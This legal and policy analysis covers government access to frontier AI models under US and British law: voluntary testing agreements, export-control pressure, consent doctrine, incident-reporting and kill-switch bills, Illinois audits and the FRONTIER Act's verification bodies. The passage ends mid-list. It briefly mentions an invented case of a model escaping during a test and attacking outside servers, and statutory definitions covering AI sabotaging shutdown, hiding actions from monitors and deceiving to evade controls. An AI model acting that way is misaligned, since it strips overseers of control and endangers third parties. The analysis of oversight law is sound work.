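Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has given officials the power to evaluate a frontier model against its developer's will. Both governments test models before release with the developers' agreement. The officials' authority comes from that consent, so the law on consent determines what they may do.

### The reporting order of 2023

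The US government once required developers to report on their models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information on how companies trained their most powerful models, who held the weights, how companies protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

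*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies section 705 of the Act as the main basis for these demands. The section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, premises and property. Wilful refusal is a crime. But officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and the inquiry must help to administer or enforce the Act.

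The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter for defence, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Critics of the 2023 order objected that the Act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument dubious. No court had considered it by mid-2024 because nobody had sued.

President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. The repeal ended the reporting programme but left section 705 unchanged. Congress had last renewed the Act until September 2025, so a new reporting order would depend on a later renewal or on a clause in section 705 that extends the power for two years after the Act lapses.

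### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that requests access from developers but does not require it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs three bodies to design a voluntary framework with developers: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks.

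Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

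The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. The order does not specify which agency will test the models that developers submit.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. It also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored section 3(c).

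The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A requirement on use could serve as a purpose limit, for example by letting the NSA study a model's hacking ability but not build a case against its developer. The order leaves the wording of these requirements to the framework.

The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others had reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered. The framework was still unpublished in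 mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it contains a purpose limit or lets testers ask for logs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that, under a voluntary scheme, major developers might decline to take part, or officials might define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. It adds that companies that do take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and test results.

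### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was testing models by agreement before the June order. Its predecessor signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the department later renegotiated them. In May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

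By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and evaluators from across the government may take part. A developer that thinks it is dealing with a standards body may therefore also be showing its model to other agencies.

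The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. British ministers can generally make agreements as a private person could, so the institute needed no statute to start testing. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers accepted the idea of government testing. A year later, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

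But the institute cannot demand a model, enter an office or fine anyone, so it could not compel Anthropic to submit its latest model when the company declined in September 2026. Access may also depend on the US government, because, as Conner points out, it is unclear whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Consent under the threat of export controls

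Anthropic gave the US government a preview of its new models in June 2026 and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. On 12 June the Commerce Department still imposed export controls on two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

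It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Any developer now asked to take part voluntarily knows that the department can restrict access in this way. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice.

Commercial pressure alone does not make consent invalid. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), a case about a car search, the Supreme Court held that consent must be free of express or implied duress or coercion, and that judges should look at all the circumstances. Officials do not have to tell people that they may refuse. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), however, a woman let police into her house after they told her they had a warrant. Prosecutors later relied on her consent rather than a warrant, but the Court held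 that the consent was invalid because she had only given way to a claim of legal authority.

Lower courts usually accept consent given after a truthful warning, such as when officers who have grounds for a warrant say they will apply for one. By analogy, if the Commerce Department can lawfully restrict a dangerous model, a developer's consent is probably still valid after a warning that the department may do so. The consent could be invalid if officials threatened controls they had no power to impose, or used the threat to obtain something unrelated to exports, such as incident logs.

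A developer cannot easily find out in advance whether such a threat is lawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a developer would have to argue that the department had breached the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Anthropic's models, has sued over the June directive. Anthropic did not sue, and HSF Kramer concludes that negotiation may bring faster results than litigation.

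A court would probably find that a large developer consented freely if its lawyers negotiated an access agreement over several weeks. A developer that handed over its logs to escape a 90-minute deadline would have a much stronger claim of coercion, especially since no judge could have heard its objections in time.

### How far consent extends

In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a driver whom police suspected of carrying drugs let an officer search his car. The officer opened a paper bag on the floor and found cocaine. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the scope of consent depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange. A reasonable person would expect a search for drugs to include bags. The Court said that consent to search a car boot would probably not extend to breaking open a locked briefcase inside it.

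Suppose the testers in the invented example had been working under an agreement with CAISI, not a statute, and the agreement covered the cyber risk of one released model. A reasonable person would not expect them to read another model's incident logs. But the developer set the account permissions and left the logs open, so the logs are more like the paper bag in *Jimeno* than the locked briefcase. The developer still has the better argument, because *Jimeno* ties the scope of consent to the stated object of the search, but the result would be less certain if the agreement described the purpose of the testing loosely.

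The stated purpose of access can matter more than its level. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic offered outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could monitor its safety practices. If a developer gave government testers the same access for that purpose, they would have an obvious reason to read its incident logs.

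A developer can also withdraw its consent, but only for the future. In *Mason v. Pulliam* (1977), a taxpayer had lent records to a tax agent and then demanded them back. The Fifth Circuit ordered the agent to return them, along with any copies made after the demand, but the withdrawal did not undo what the agent had lawfully done before it. A developer that closes the accounts during a test can stop further access, but officials will still know what they have already read.

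### Passing findings to enforcement agencies

CAISI cannot fine a developer for hiding an incident. An enforcement agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, or a state attorney general, might be able to if it learned of the incident and a law applied. No general federal rule confines business information to the agency that first received it, and the June order has no rule on passing findings to enforcers. The same order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main computer-crime statute generally requires intent, so an accidental escape would be hard to prosecute under it, but a developer's lawyers would still want to know who will read the test results.

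In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let officials inspect his accounts, and federal agents found evidence of fraud during an inspection. The Supreme Court held that he had given up his privacy in business documents related to the contract and allowed prosecutors to use the evidence, though it later vacated the judgment on other grounds. A developer that consents to an inspection of certain records should therefore assume that officials can use them against it, unless the agreement provides otherwise.

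Officials may not obtain consent by deceit, however. In *United States v. Tweel* (1977), an accountant asked a tax agent whether a "special agent" was involved in an audit, because that would have meant a criminal investigation. The tax agent said no, which was literally true, but did not disclose that the Justice Department's organised-crime section had requested the audit. The Fifth Circuit excluded the records that the agent had copied. A developer could rely on *Tweel* if CAISI described a test as research when an enforcement agency had asked for it. Its case would be weaker if the testers had been honest and decided only afterwards to share a finding.

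An agreement can forbid such sharing, but a breach does not necessarily keep the evidence out of court. If the developer consented to the testers reading the logs, their later breach of a promise is not an unlawful search. A judge might treat it like the breach of internal rules in *Caceres* and admit the evidence. The developer might get damages if the agreement was a binding contract, which a memorandum of understanding may not be. A clause would protect the developer better if it limited consent to access for the named purpose and barred any agency from using the findings in a penalty case. Even then, the agreement might not bind a state or an agency that had not signed it.

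Britain has no AI regulator that could fine the developer in the example for failing to report the incident. But if the incident had exposed personal data, the institute's findings could interest the Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law and has statutory powers to demand information. The institute would have to consider whether its duty of confidence allowed it to share the findings, and a court could weigh that duty against the public interest in disclosure.

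### Trade secrets and public records

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Model weights and internal logs given to an agency under a written promise of confidentiality should easily qualify.

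Test results are less protected from disclosure, because the government produces them itself. In 2010 the Second Circuit ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans, reasoning that it had generated this information rather than obtained it from the borrowers. CAISI's scores for a model might fall outside Exemption 4 for the same reason, unless they revealed information the developer had supplied. A separate exemption for properly classified records may cover much of the testing under the June order.

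The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Companies cannot sue under the Act directly, but in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court allowed them to challenge an agency's decision to release their information. These protections mainly concern disclosure to outsiders and are less likely to prevent one agency from sharing a file with another for official use.

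In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data, or uses them to assess a competitor's product, after a statute has guaranteed their confidentiality. Monsanto, a chemicals company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides. It had no claim for data submitted without such a guarantee. So it matters whether a developer has a firm promise of confidentiality before it hands over its weights, and whether the official who makes the promise has the authority to do so.

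British law offers similar protection. Public bodies can refuse to release information that would damage a company's commercial interests, but only if the public interest favours secrecy. They can also refuse if disclosure would be an actionable breach of confidence.

### Two bills that would compel access or reports

On the day of the June order, Representative Josh Gottheimer said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His American AI Security Act, introduced with Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to let the NSA review the most powerful models before release, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to the government news site MeriTalk.

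The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the NSA had too few staff to finish in time.

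The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government intervene after something has gone wrong. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. A text dated ten days earlier would require developers to report "covered incidents" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The department could order a shutdown after such an incident, and could subpoena documents and testimony.

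| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release, or deployment after a substantial modification | A covered incident |
| Main authority | NSA | Department of Homeland Security |
| Access | The model and information about its training, tests and planned deployment | Incident reports, subpoenas, and inspections to verify emergency orders |
| Pressure to comply | Deployment generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
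| Status in early December 2026 | In the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

Covered incidents under the Kill Switch Act include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or getting out of control. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. But the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Because the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

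The bill's text gives some support to the opposite reading. It defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" that simulates real conditions, and an agent attacking another company's servers has left that environment. The developer would answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term it does not define. Congress could settle the point by stating that the exclusion ends when a model affects a system outside the test.

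The bill's definition of a covered company causes another problem. It applies to an operator that offers a covered system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, the law would not cover a new model in its first year, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. If it means all of the company's covered systems, the large developers qualify, but it is still doubtful whether the law covers a model that only employees use. The department could revise the definitions by rule.

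In the invented example, the developer might therefore have had no duty to report the incident under this bill, even if the model had escaped during ordinary work. If it did have a duty, voluntary disclosure would count in its favour when the department set the fine. The bill would exempt non-public information that companies submit from public records requests, but it would not forbid the department from sharing it with other agencies.

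Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed by then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and from January Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Lieu is already drafting a wider bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Democrat, Lori Trahan, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors.

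## Audits by private bodies under Illinois law and the proposed FRONTIER Act

Governments can also leave inspection to a private auditor and receive a report. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would introduce them nationally.

With private audits, the government does not have to recruit its own experts, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. This can make auditors less truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors hired by the factories they inspected routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central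 fund and had some readings rechecked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Only those with annual revenue, including that of affiliates, above $500 million must hire an auditor every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

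The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the state does not license auditors, and a developer may replace an auditor it considers too critical.

The audit tests compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor therefore checks whether the company followed its plan, and does not have to judge whether the plan was good enough. The framework must cover models that only employees use, so the auditor cannot examine only released products. The audit does not cover section 15, which contains the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, so an auditor might examine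 how staff responded to a model's escape without checking whether they reported it.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews or access to computer systems, so a developer could argue that it has to provide only documents. The auditor could reply that it must assess the developer's internal controls, which is hard to do without talking to staff.

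The Illinois attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, failing to report a critical safety incident and failing to follow the company's own framework. The Act does not list refusing to show the auditor a document as a violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary access is not the audit the Act requires.

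### What Illinois officials receive

Under the text of SB 315, officials get a redacted copy of the auditor's report, though summaries of the Act disagree on whether they get the full one. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both may also ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions".

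The confusion may come from section 15, which exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers "in the possession of" officials from public records requests. This implies that officials might obtain such documents, but it gives them no right to demand them. The exemption may be left over from an earlier draft, since the same list refers to employees' reports under section 30, although the rules on those reports are in section 20. The exemption would still matter if a developer volunteered the full report or the attorney general obtained it through pre-trial disclosure.

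Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and they must generally explain each redaction. Embarrassment alone does not justify redacting an incident, but a description of how an agent escaped could reveal a security flaw. The developer first decides what to redact, and the Act gives officials no way to check that decision short of going to court.

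### California and New York

The Illinois audit duty has no equivalent in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Otherwise the three laws are similar. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

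| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
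| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A law-firm analysis in the National Law Review predicts that New York's new office will request documents from developers. But the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, does not give the office power to subpoena records, inspect a company or order an audit. The office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information about what happened after a critical incident. It could probably require every developer to file a follow-up report, but it would have a weak case for a rule letting its staff examine a developer's logs, because the Act mentions only reporting and publication.

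Older laws fill part of the gap. New York's attorney general can subpoena a business suspected of repeated or persistent illegality, and California's can subpoena records on matters within the state Justice Department's jurisdiction. The head of New York's Department of Financial Services can issue subpoenas under the state's financial laws, but a developer could dispute whether that power extends to the RAISE Act, because the Act is part of the General Business Law.

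### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), another member of the House said that outside auditing is one of the few ideas that both the large developers and safety advocates support.

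The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit, similar to Illinois's, for developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. It sets out the auditor's access more clearly than the Illinois law does, allowing the auditor to examine records and systems and speak to staff.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and whether staff follow them. The bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Experts disagree widely about both, so an IVO would have a lot of discretion.

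A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs after approving their methods and checking their independence from the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule would give IVOs a reason to report problems. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the technology changes, whereas a testing method written into law would soon be out of date.

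The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit it first. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough.

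The bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some of them mandatory. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict or suspend the model, even if only employees used it. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

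Officials would see more under the FRONTIER Act than they do under Illinois law. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could read an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials on request. The bill is inconsistent about the annual compliance audits. One clause gives both officials only redacted reports, even on request, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication they redact. If both clauses apply, only the Under Secretary would get the full compliance report. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted some of its auditing provisions clarified, according to Capitol Releases.

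A developer that denied an IVO access could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. An IVO could refer the refusal to the US attorney general, who could also ask a court to order access. State attorneys general could opt in to receive IVO reports and bring similar lawsuits. The bill would give officials no power to enter a developer's premises themselves, and it has no purpose limit or rule on excluding evidence.

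IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that an IVO caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company could not sue a careless IVO for financial losses from such a catastrophe. The immunity would not cover compliance auditors, and would not normally protect an IVO that leaked a developer's secrets.

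### Federal audits in place of state ones

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could argue that its existing law is not new, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but compliance audits would begin a year later, and IVO assessments at least a year after the first suitable IVO received its licence. The Illinois audits could therefore end before any federal audit took place. AVERI asked Congress not to displace state laws until their replacements were ready.

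Trahan has since proposed changes to the bill. According to a summary dated 19 November, the revised bill would preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported this a week later, when no new bill text had been released. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

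The Illinois law could be stricter than the proposed federal FRONTIER Act for one company and weaker for another, so it may be hard to decide which is weaker overall. Illinois requires audits of companies with high revenue, whatever they spend on AI. The federal bill sets a much lower revenue threshold but also requires high AI spending. Illinois gives its auditor narrower access than the federal bill does.

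### When an auditor acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those who act for it. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from an office. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), courier staff opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, and the Court held that federal agents could look again at what the staff had already seen. If an auditor counts as private, a developer cannot use the Fourth Amendment to keep the auditor's findings out of court, even if it read far more than it should have.

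*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) limits that rule. Federal regulations required railways to take blood and urine samples from workers after serious accidents, and allowed them to test workers in some other cases. The government argued that the optional tests were private. The Court disagreed, because the regulations overrode conflicting state laws and union agreements, gave the government a right to the results, and forbade the railways to bargain away their power to test. Workers who refused a test had to come off duty. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, given the danger impaired workers posed to the public.

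Courts have applied this distinction in later cases about images of child abuse. US law requires internet companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them, and appeals courts have generally treated companies as private when they scan users' files on their own initiative. But in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that the nonprofit that receives these reports was a government entity or agent. Congress had given it special duties and powers, and the government paid for much of its work.

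An Illinois auditor is probably a private party, not a government inspector. The developer chooses the auditor, and state officials do not direct the work and receive only a redacted report. A developer could still argue that the state is responsible for the search because the law requires the audit. The state could reply that federal law also requires a yearly audit of a listed company's accounts. Courts do not generally treat the accountants who do those audits as government inspectors.

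An IVO is more likely to count as a government agent. The government would license it, approve its methods and receive its full reports, and a developer that kept it out could owe $1 million a day. The developer's case would be strongest if the Under Secretary had ordered an assessment after a particular incident, because the government would then have chosen its timing and subject. No court has ruled on a scheme like this.

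If IVOs are government agents, their access must be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The government could rely on the outcome in *Skinner* and on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to keep records and report large transactions. The developer would cite *Patel*, under which a company must be able to object before it faces a penalty. The bill has no such procedure. A court would have to impose the penalties, but they could build up from the first day of a refusal, even if the developer honestly thought the request went too far. Congress could solve this by adding a short period for objections.

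An employee who answered an IVO's questions under threat of dismissal could also argue, if later prosecuted, that the government had compelled the answers. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that US authorities had in effect outsourced an investigation of interest-rate rigging to Deutsche Bank. The bank had told a trader to answer its lawyers' questions or lose the job, so the judge treated the answers as compelled by the government. The trader got no relief, because prosecutors had not used the answers at trial.

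### Audit reports in court

Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general has to sue to collect the penalties for refusing an audit or hiding an incident, so the ordinary rules of evidence apply. An audit report is hearsay if one side offers it to prove that its contents are true, because its author wrote it outside court. A judge may still admit it as a business record, but might exclude the auditor's opinions unless the auditor testifies as an expert. The developer's written reply to an IVO is easier to admit, since a party generally cannot object to its own statements as hearsay. Logs that a computer generates automatically are usually not hearsay.

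Federal law recognises no privilege for what a company tells its auditor. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Internal Revenue Service demanded an accounting firm's working papers on an oil company's possible tax debts. The Supreme Court refused to protect the papers, reasoning that an independent auditor owes a duty to the public as well as to its client. That reasoning also applies to AI auditors, especially IVOs. Illinois has a privilege for licensed accountants, but an AI safety auditor would not normally hold that licence.

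A developer's confidential conversations with its lawyers are privileged, but the developer usually loses that protection if it shows a record of them to an outside auditor. Protection for material that lawyers prepare for litigation is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte LLP* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical had not lost it by showing such material to its auditor, because the auditor was not an opponent and was expected to keep the material confidential. The same argument should work for an Illinois auditor bound to secrecy. It is much weaker for an IVO, which would have to give its supporting materials to the attorney general, the developer's likely opponent in court.

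The FRONTIER Act would entitle IVOs to "unredacted materials" and makes no exception for privileged ones. A court would probably not read that phrase as overriding privilege, because Congress is normally explicit when it does that. A careful developer would still keep its lawyers' analysis of an incident separate from the logs and technical findings it gives an IVO.

### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

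Congress may give private bodies a role in regulating other companies only if the government supervises them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest, because it gave companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law under which producers proposed prices and a federal agency made the final decision.

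The main modern test of private enforcement powers under federal law comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress allowed a private authority to write and enforce safety rules for racing under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. The authority could examine records, issue subpoenas and impose fines. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that its enforcement powers were unconstitutional, because the commission could review a punishment only after the authority had imposed it. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits rejected similar challenges. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in which it had just allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the company answered to a federal agency that made the final decisions.

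An IVO would have less power than the racing authority. It could not issue subpoenas, fine a developer or forbid a release, and the Under Secretary would have to approve its methods. An IVO with ties to a competitor should not get a licence, which avoids the problem in *Carter Coal*. The bill would therefore probably survive a challenge, but it would be more vulnerable if Congress required an IVO's approval to release a model and gave the developer no appeal to an official. A similar challenge to SB 315 under the state constitution would be weak because the Illinois auditor makes no binding decisions.

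### The invented example with a private auditor

Suppose an auditor working under SB 315, rather than a regulator, reads the unreleased model's logs in the invented example. The auditor is probably acting within its role, because the developer's framework must cover internal models and the response to critical incidents. If the auditor reports the incident as a breach of the framework and the developer does not redact that passage, the attorney general learns of the breach.

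The attorney general might still be unable to prove that the developer failed to report a critical safety incident. In Illinois, a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attorney general could more easily sue the developer for breaking its own framework, which carries the same maximum penalty.

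If the auditor acted privately, the developer could not have the findings excluded as the product of an unlawful search. It could seek to exclude them if the attorney general had heard rumours and asked the auditor to look for this incident, because the auditor would have been searching on the state's behalf. If the auditor leaked the logs on its own initiative, the developer could sue it for breach of contract, but the attorney general could probably still use the logs.

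The developer would face greater legal risk under the FRONTIER Act, which treats any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and requires the developer to report it within 72 hours. A developer that failed to report for 100 days after the deadline could owe up to $100 million. It could argue that a model still in testing falls outside the definition of a frontier model because it is not yet "used" in commerce, but the bill repeatedly refers to internal use.

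If the developer is large enough to need an IVO, the IVO may read the logs during its regular assessment, which covers internal models. The clause on referring violations to the attorney general applies only to the bill's section on IVOs, so it doesn't cover the reporting duty, which is in another section. This gap matters little because the attorney general can read the IVO's report and the supporting logs on request.

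The developer would have a better argument if the Under Secretary had ordered an extra assessment of cyber risk in one released model, and the IVO's staff had used that assessment to read the other model's logs. A court that saw the IVO as a government agent might find that the staff had exceeded the order, and some courts might then exclude the logs from a penalty case. The government would answer that the IVO would inevitably have found the logs in its next regular assessment, at most six months later. That answer would be convincing if the IVO's approved plan required it to review every incident log.

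The developer can't make any of these arguments without knowing which files the auditor opened. Illinois law lets the developer impose security protocols, and the FRONTIER Act would allow reasonable protocols narrowly tailored to protect the developer's secrets. Both would probably allow the developer to require a record of every file the auditor opens.

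## Safe harbours in aviation, environmental and cybersecurity law

The developer in the invented example gave inspectors wide access and was fined for what they found. Pilots, factory owners and network operators face a similar risk when they report their own mistakes, and US law has long protected some of them. It does so in four ways, which some programmes combine.

| Design | What the government promises | Main examples |
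|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalty | A smaller fine for a violation that a company discloses and corrects | The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy |
| Immunity | No penalty for the person or company that discloses | The Aviation Safety Action Program, some state audit laws |
| Limit on use | Regulators may not use the disclosed information for enforcement | The cybersecurity laws of 2015 and 2022 |
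| Separation | Enforcement staff do not receive the reports or join the inspections | NASA's aviation reporting system, the law on chemical weapons inspections |

### Lower fines for environmental violations

Since the mid-1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations of federal environmental law. Civil penalties usually have two parts, according to the EPA. One reflects the severity, or "gravity", of the violation, and the other recovers what the company gained by not complying.

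In the current version of its audit policy, the EPA (2000) waives the whole gravity part if a company meets nine conditions, which Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure* lists:

- The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
- No law or permit required the monitoring that revealed it.
- The company told the EPA within 21 days.
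- It did so before the EPA or anyone else would have found the violation.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days.
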